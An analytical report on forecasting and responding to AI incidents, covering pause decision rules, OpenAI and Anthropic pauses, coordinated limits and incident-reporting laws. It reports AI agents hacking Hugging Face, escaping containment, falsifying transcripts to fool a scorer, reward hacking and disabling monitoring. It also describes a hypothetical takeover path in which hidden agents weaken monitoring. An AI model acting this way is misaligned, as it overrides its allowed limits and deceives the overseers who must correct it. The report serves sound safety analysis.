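| Chance of a break-in with a pause | 20% | 2% |
| How often managers pause | 80% | 10% |

Pausing halves the risk in both columns. But in 200 incidents, managers would pause 90 times, 80 of them after severe incidents, and about 16 break-ins would follow. They would carry on 110 times, mostly after mild incidents, and about 12 break-ins would follow. A perfectly accurate forecaster would therefore put the chance of a break-in at 18% with a pause and 11% without one. A manager who read that difference as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that pausing raises the risk.

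The forecaster can avoid this error by learning what the managers know before they decide, or by giving separate forecasts for severe and mild incidents. A company could also toss a coin to decide borderline cases and compare the results, though few would do this after a serious break-in.

### The crash estimate for the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. About a week later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond.

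On 3 December, FAA staff estimated what would happen if pilots had this reminder but Boeing never fixed the software. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, they predicted more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, or about one crash every two years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019.

The FAA had already decided to require a design change, so it did not intend to let the forecast come true. It still had to decide whether to ground the aircraft until the fix arrived. For that, it needed to know the chance of a crash in the next seven months, when far fewer aircraft would be flying than the forecast assumed. By a rough calculation from the Committee's figures, 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years would mean about one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The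 387 aircraft in the fleet by March 2019 would fly about 226 such years in seven months, so the risk of a crash was just over 2%. That is very high for an airliner, but it sounds far less alarming than 15 crashes, which may help to explain why waiting seemed tolerable.

Both figures depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. The House Transportation Committee thought this far too optimistic. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, compared with the four seconds in FAA guidance, and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow pilot can't establish a failure rate, but the test was a good reason to repeat the calculation with a higher rate. If one pilot in 10 failed, the risk of a crash before July would rise to more than 20%.

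The aircraft kept flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. A review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, but the FAA refused to tell the Committee who in its senior leadership knew about it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In February 2019, he told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Less than a month later, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing everyone on board.

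The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later testified that the regulator had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. But he said in written answers that the FAA knew after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, and that it had settled on a design change before the estimate was complete. The Committee's account does not describe any decision that changed because of the estimate.

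### Ajeya Cotra's six-month forecast

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, published her personal view of it in late August 2026. *Alone again*, an essay on the possibility of an AI takeover, quotes her as writing that the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She also expected extremely rapid advances over the next six months.

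Nobody could score either statement, because "more than 50% of the way" is a distance rather than a probability and "rapid advances" doesn't specify an outcome. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. On 30 August, she clarified that she expected agents to be capable by then of establishing a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The six-month period ends in late February 2027.

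In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra qualified the forecast, saying agents would probably have this ability by then "unless there's a dramatic improvement" in companies' security. She said it might already be possible, but that she lacked the expertise and knew too little about companies' security to be sure.

Cotra's forecast goes beyond what METR, where she works, found in a pilot assessment in February and March. According to a Meetup notice for a METR talk, agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to avoid human detection indefinitely. The main change Cotra expects is in agents' ability to stay hidden.

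She reasons partly from how fast the behaviour got worse. The typical public case from early 2026 was a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. By July, hundreds of agents were cooperating for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. Another equally large increase in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could give agents a strong motive to keep a hidden operation going.

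Cotra also argues that hiding from people would not have been much harder for the agents than what they did. She thinks that if they had expected a human rather than an automated scorer to check their transcripts, they might have read staff messages and coordinated to keep quiet. They were also always short of computing budget, so extra agents that no human had launched or limited would have been very useful to them.

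She then describes a possible path to takeover. The hidden agents recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring while staff hand over more and more work to AI. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems. She doesn't date these later steps, and a reader could accept the six-month forecast while doubting all of them.

Cotra herself gives the best evidence against the forecast. The agents barely thought about humans, and those that got into OpenAI's network on 19 July were so conspicuous that security staff soon shut them down. She considers this reassurance fragile because the same models understand people well when they work as chatbots. Her concern is plausible, but it is a guess about how the models would behave under different instructions, and nobody could rerun the main model to check.

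The trend is also weakly supported, because it rests on two points in time and the earlier one includes only cases that companies and researchers had made public by then. If worse cases had gone unpublished, the increase in severity was smaller than it looked. The July set-up was also unusually bad, with many impossible tasks and a shared channel that nobody was watching, so some of the increase came from the test rather than the models.

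Other critics object to describing software as if it had desires. Cotra replies with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to something if doing so helps predict its behaviour. This seems a good enough answer for a forecaster, but it means that such descriptions are useful only as far as they predict behaviour accurately, and an agent that wants to pass one test may not want to survive after it.

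Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, expects AI research to become largely self-accelerating only in the 2030s. She answered that more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden deployment, but that it was not obvious they would. They disagree mostly about the later steps.

The six-month forecast will be hard to grade even in March 2027, because it is about what agents could do, and a successful rogue deployment would go undetected. It would be more useful to forecast whether outside testers at a named developer will show, by a set date, that its agents can keep an unauthorised operation running for 30 days despite the company's real monitoring.

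### Other forecasts after the July incident

Few of the other public predictions are easier to score. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, from a careers-advice nonprofit, concludes that losing control of powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe within 1–10 years, but "could" is compatible with almost any probability. The piece also lists later attacks by agents on a German wiki, a gym's booking site and an Australian government healthcare site, none of which did significant damage. A prediction of more incidents by autumn would have been right, but not a prediction that they would get steadily worse, at least judging by these three.

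The closest thing to a forecast with a known outcome concerns what the models could do in July. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that earlier expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had pointed to models capable of such an attack. It treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter. It was published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, when hindsight would make the earlier signs stand out. Still, benchmarks measure ability directly, so ability may well be easier to forecast than inclination.

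### How accurate forecasters are

On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Metaculus compares a team of 10 professional forecasters with a team of the 10 best bots, which are programs that use AI models to forecast. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time.

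| Season | Professionals' lead over the bot team (points per question) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

In that comparison, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Picking good bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

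Other contests had similar results. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander) reports that people took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup and an AI system came third. In the summer cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places by late August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), and AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

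A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025, superforecasters were ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 to GPT-4.5's 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. A forecaster who always gave a probability of about 72% to the outcome that occurred would score 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had probably closed by July 2026.

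*The copier line* points to a weakness in that result. Some ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. A forecaster could do well on such questions by copying the price, but a new kind of AI incident has no market price to copy.

### Why this skill may not carry over

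Contest questions are mostly about events such as elections, company sales and military strikes. Forecasters can look up how often similar events happened before, and they learn within months whether they were right. There is no public record of a rogue deployment lasting half a year, so people must estimate its probability from an argument.

Brier scores are also a weak test of skill at forecasting rare disasters. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%. If it doesn't happen, their scores differ by only 0.0024. Even after 100 independent questions like this, the better forecaster would fail to come out ahead about 8% of the time. A regulator deciding whether to ground a fleet might act very differently at 5% than at 1%, but could wait decades for enough cases to learn which forecaster to trust. Long horizons make this worse, because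 a 30-year crash estimate can't be scored in time to influence anyone.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If Cotra's warning leads companies to improve their security and no rogue deployment appears, the forecast may look like a false alarm even though it helped. A reassuring forecast can make itself wrong by encouraging people to drop the precautions it depended on. Cotra's "unless" partly deals with this problem by limiting the forecast to cases where security does not improve dramatically. But people would then have to agree, preferably before February, on what counts as a dramatic improvement.

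Forecasters could build a more relevant record by starting with smaller questions after each incident. They could estimate the chance that investigators will find another victim within 30 days, or that the company will revise its account of the model's motives within 90 days. Anthropic revised its account of its models' break-ins after about two months, so a question like that would already have resolved.

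## Deciding how fast and how strongly to respond

A forecast puts a number on a danger, but someone still has to decide whether the number is high enough to justify acting. The usual rule is to act when the expected benefit is larger than the cost:

probability of danger × loss averted > cost of acting

Suppose a company's agents have escaped from a test environment. If the escape is a sign of a real danger, that danger will cause a loss of 10,000 units, a measure that combines money, injuries and lost trust. Pausing training for a month would prevent half of that loss but would itself cause a loss of 100 units. The pause is worth it if the probability of a real danger times 5,000 is more than 100, which means a probability above 2%.

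A company that follows this rule will usually seem to have overreacted. If it pauses 20 times, each time with a 5% chance that the danger is real, about 19 of the pauses will prove unnecessary. The pauses are still worthwhile, because together they cause 2,000 units of loss and prevent 5,000 on average.

The threshold for pausing depends heavily on how much of the loss a pause would avert. If a rival would soon cause the same disaster anyway, pausing might avert only 5% of the loss, and the threshold would rise to 20%. A company that expects outsiders to bear nine-tenths of the loss would also set its threshold at 20% if it counted only its own share. A company can legitimately take the rival's behaviour into account, but it should not ignore other people's losses, because doing so makes it wait too long.

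The rule works badly for the largest dangers. If the possible loss is 10 million units, the threshold falls to 0.002%, and nobody can tell a probability of 0.002% from one ten times smaller. For extinction or near-extinction, the rule mostly shows that a tiny probability can matter, and people still have to argue about whether the probability is tiny or zero.

### What a week of investigation is worth

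The company could also investigate for a week before deciding. If the chance of real danger is 5% and the investigation always finds the truth, it would prevent a needless pause 95% of the time, saving 95 units on average. But the hazard would continue during that week. Suppose that, if the danger is real, the delay forfeits a tenth of the 5,000 units that an immediate pause would have averted. The average loss from waiting is then 25 units (5% of 500), so investigating first is better than pausing immediately by 70 units on average.

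| Chance the danger is real | Average saving from avoiding a needless pause | Average loss from a week's delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 10 | Investigate first |
| 5% | 95 | 25 | Investigate first |
| 10% | 90 | 50 | Investigate first |
| 20% | 80 | 100 | Pause first |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | Pause first |

Investigating first is better than pausing immediately if the probability that the danger is real is below about 17%. If a week's delay made half of the avertable loss unavoidable, that threshold would fall to about 4%. Real investigations can also be wrong. At a 5% probability of danger, an investigation that missed a real danger one time in five would be only 26 units better than an immediate pause, instead of 70.

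Investigating can be worthwhile even when pausing is not. At a 1% chance of danger, the average loss is 100 units from doing nothing, 150 from pausing, and 56 from investigating for a week and then acting on the answer.

Stopping only the affected run while investigating is usually better than pausing everything or letting everything run. Suppose the company loses 5 units by doing this, and it contains the danger. If the chance of real danger is 5%, that is 90 units better than an immediate pause. At 20%, where waiting would be a mistake, it is still 75 units better than an immediate pause. This is the main argument for starting with small steps the company can undo, such as stopping one run, before the incident does harm it can't undo, such as exposing another company's stolen data.

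A short stop helps only if it contains the hazard and people use the time to learn something. OpenAI stopped its tests for two days in early July and restarted them without finding out why its agents kept trying to get out. Some drastic steps destroy information. Deleting a suspect model, for example, would remove the danger it poses but would also make it impossible to rerun the incident.

### False alarms

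These calculations treat each alarm separately, but a needless response can cause harm and may make people slower to respond next time. If each false alarm added 150 units of harm through lost credibility, the threshold for the month's pause would rise from 2% to nearly 5%.

The standard example is the American vaccination campaign of 1976. In February, a new strain of swine influenza killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey and infected about 200 others. Scientists thought it might resemble the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn, but no pandemic came. The vaccine appeared to cause roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, and the government suspended the campaign in December.

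Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the 1976 decision to vaccinate Americans against swine flu for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). Experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, which could easily justify making a vaccine. The reviewers mainly objected that officials had decided more than they needed to in March. Officials could have ordered the vaccine then and decided later whether to give it, with a list of findings that would change their minds. By the autumn, no outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix.

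David Sencer, who ran the Centers for Disease Control at the time, considered stockpiling the vaccine but decided against it because influenza might spread faster than doctors could give the injections. He still defended the campaign 30 years later, arguing that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. His worry about speed was reasonable in March, but it was a weaker reason to begin injections in October, after months without another outbreak.

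Regulatory false alarms seem to be less common than critics of precaution suppose. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In most of the others, they judged that the risk was real, the science was still unsettled or no regulator had acted on the alarm.

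This is good evidence against the critics' list, but the 88 cases were not a random sample, so they can't show what share of all warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner also set a demanding standard by leaving out cases in which the science was unsettled, even though an alarm can be expensive and unnecessary before anyone has proved it so.

False alarms make people ignore later warnings in some settings more than in others. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected. But false alarms seem to matter less for hurricanes. In 1996, two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in South Carolina and then came ashore further north. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that this did little to make residents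 ignore warnings. Residents could follow a hurricane's path for days and see why officials had been worried, whereas people warned of a tornado have only minutes to act and often see no sign of danger.

Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied collision alerts in American air traffic control. Nearly half were false, yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to real ones. Controllers can check an alert against their radar in seconds, but someone checking an AI agent may have to read a transcript millions of words long. The tornado study may therefore be the closer comparison for AI incidents.

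Anthropic admits that its staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now making such warnings harder to dismiss and trying to make them more precise. Precision probably matters more, because making warnings harder to dismiss doesn't ensure that staff read them carefully.

### From stopping a run to withdrawing a product

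A developer has several possible responses to an incident, roughly in order of cost:

| Response | What it stops | What it leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | The activity in progress | A model that may do the same next time | AISI stopped its hacking tests within an hour of an alert in July 2026. |
| Restrict access | The use of certain tools, networks or credentials | The model's inclination to look for another way | OpenAI halted research runs in which models could execute code. |
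| Quarantine a model | All further use of that model | Other models with similar training | OpenAI locked away its internal research model. |
| Pause training | Further gains in ability, and the learning of bad habits | Models already in use | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. |
| Withdraw a product | Harm to customers | Copies that outsiders already hold | In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. |

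How much a response costs is a poor guide to whether it fits an incident. Withdrawing a product is expensive, but it achieves nothing if the problem was a badly built test. If training taught the model to break rules, a developer can stop one run after another without fixing the cause.

OpenAI used most of these responses after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. This is close to the approach of taking the easy steps first, since OpenAI stopped work broadly before it began the slower task of sorting safe work from unsafe.

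OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and it was where the July agents had learned to probe systems they should have left alone. In mid-August, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while OpenAI tested smaller ones. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) accurately describes this as a pause in "some aspects" of training.

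OpenAI paused partly because of the break-in and partly because it had found early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the new measures as part of a broader tightening for more capable models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused for the break-in alone.

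Monitoring requires computing power continuously. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses about 20% as much as the models it monitors. This corresponds to the regular premium in the earlier example, which OpenAI accepts so that it can investigate sooner and pause less often.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside partners, and briefly paused its own tests. It also suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some were still suspended at the end of August. Before resuming the outside tests, it asked its partners to check that every task could be solved and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that might be false ("You do not have internet access").

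Anthropic had taken other costly steps before the summer's incidents. In February, it threw away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking, then resumed from an earlier saved copy. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, with written conditions for when each team could return.

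The engineers' move was not a response to the July disclosures, since most teams had met their conditions by early summer. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked evaluations in all this work, especially those run by outside contractors, where its models' break-ins happened. The February rollback is the better example of how to respond to a warning, because it was quick, lost three days, and removed a bad habit before the model could build on it.

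### Minutes for agents, hours for people

OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead. People at the company worked on a different timescale, even after it had tightened its rules:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| One agent's deadline for others to act, July | 6 minutes |
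| OpenAI's monitors flag a new escape, 20 September | 15 minutes |
| Time OpenAI's staff have to rule out a false positive before pausing | 30 minutes |
| The September run continues after the flag | 2½ hours |
| OpenAI begins stopping its tests after the alert of 19 July | 5½ hours |
| OpenAI pauses training after the September escape | About 5 days |

The September case was the first public test of the new safeguards. An internal research model found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitors caught this within 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown. Detection was much faster than in the spring,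 when agents used the internet for weeks, but stopping the run still took about five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most severe alerts.

OpenAI then paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the pause to the escape and reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a different problem, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. Both problems may have contributed. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

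A second pause within three months suggests that the first one partly failed, but also that OpenAI had become somewhat quicker to stop. The first pause did not produce a secure environment, but the September escape led to a halt in training within days, before anyone reported a break-in on the scale of July's.

A human response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, when three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the intrusion into Hugging Face, but it would be too slow for an attack that takes ten minutes. Automatic shutdowns are the obvious answer, and the decision rule supports making them sensitive. If stopping one run loses 5 units and would avert the same 5,000-unit loss as the month's pause, it is worth doing whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. People can then take longer over expensive decisions, such as whether to halt training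 across the company. But somebody has to test the shutdown regularly, because one that fails when staff are relying on it may be worse than none.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

A pause at one company does little to slow the others. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison reported 1,324 by 2 August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

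The open letter from AI lab employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was similarly cautious, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

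There is a practical case for this, though one can also read it as a way to look responsible without giving anything up. A company that wants to slow down with its rivals needs some way to check that they have done so, and the tools for that don't exist. There might not be time to build them after a disaster. The number of signatories also matters, because executives will find it harder to call the idea extreme when they and their own researchers have signed on to it.

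Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. An AI company might prefer that all companies slow down rather than race, but still race because it would lose customers and its lead if it slowed down alone.

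OpenAI's two pauses show that, despite the dilemma, a company will stop for a while if its own models have just embarrassed it or if it fears that they will do worse. But the pauses were partial and fairly short, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for six months because of someone else's incident. In its August account, Anthropic treated pacing inside a company and pacing across the industry as separate tasks, and wanted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for industry-wide pacing "as soon as possible".

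### Anthropic's pause commitment

An organisation can also choose its response before an incident, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the evidence away. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the best-known attempt to do this in AI. It set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment.

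On 24 February 2026, five months before the summer's disclosures, Anthropic replaced this with a policy that has no such commitment. It gave three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic found the levels much harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

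Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a level would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels were probably more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

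These reasons all involve competition. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would lose its influence and the world might be no safer. In terms of the decision rule, it thought pausing alone would avert only a small part of the loss. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

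The critics' case is partly about trust. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. The 2023 version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", but a later one let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protection. Many people had believed the commitment was firm, and Anthropic did not correct them.

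Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have been a credible signal, because governments pay attention when a company gives up revenue over a model it thinks is too dangerous. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead publishes regular risk reports, and a report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would have much less effect.

They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had reached a level that would burden the company. The new one keeps existing safeguards and covers models used only inside the company. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

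Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it applies only to long and expensive pauses. It is not a reason why Anthropic could not keep a promise to stop for two weeks or, as Williams and Freund suggest, to require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level. OpenAI's pauses later that year suggest that a leading company can manage at least that much.

The old commitment would probably not have applied to the July break-ins anyway, because it depended on capability levels and hacking was not one of the policy's formal categories. A commitment tied to an event, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, would avoid much of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. Determining whether a model could help to build a biological weapon is a hard scientific problem, but it usually takes only days to establish whether an agent reached the internet without permission.

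### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Companies that won't pause alone could promise to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early paper on the idea, proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that a laboratory should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. However, the respondents were agreeing to a principle, which left open the hard question of how dangerous a capability must be to justify a pause.

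In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a number that companies could use. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports Pachocki's suggestion that the industry adopt perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

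loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. At 1 in 5, its perplexity is 5. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Under the proposal, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that they could understand and monitor models at that level.

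A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so for now it is a starting point for negotiation.

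Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, which helped competitors see how well its models performed. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought limiting it would be much better than limiting computing power. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, and a limit on perplexity would account for those gains.

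Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies could therefore comply with a limit on loss and keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

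In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress this would allow. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved over time at 52% of the overall pace (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, since companies that could no longer improve the first stage would try harder to improve the second.

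The July incident is another reason to doubt a perplexity limit. OpenAI later tested how often its models attacked infrastructure during the same hacking exercise, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Changing the instructions and software doesn't change the model's perplexity. The habits behind the break-in also came from reinforcement learning, which the measure doesn't account for. A perplexity limit might slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, but it would not have given anyone a reason to stop in June.

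Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measures closer to that problem. They would track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to its own risk staff's. These figures are harder to compare between companies than perplexity is, and oversight is especially hard to reduce to a number. But a company can improve its oversight score only by watching its agents more closely or by cheating, and outside evaluators with that much access would have a fair chance of noticing if it cheated.

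## What governments can require and what they have done

Companies can drop the limits they set for themselves, but governments can require them to report incidents and punish those that fail to do so. In July 2026, however, OpenAI probably had no duty under any of the main laws written for advanced AI to tell a government that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Three reporting laws

Two of the three laws compared here were in force in December 2026. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine those developers since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

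The details for California and New York come from the legal texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Injury after theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that injures or kills; some deception of the developer | The same four categories | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
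| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
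| If lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Their penalties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

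The EU's deadlines in days come from its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in?

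California said that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is clearly right for three of the four categories. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Even a confirmed theft of OpenAI's model weights would not have counted unless somebody had been hurt as a result.

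The fourth category is more debatable. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to provoke such deception are exempt, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, though mostly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether a scorer is part of the developer's monitoring. It is also unclear how large an increase in risk counts as "material". OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it revealed no material increase.

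A later case may fit the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law.

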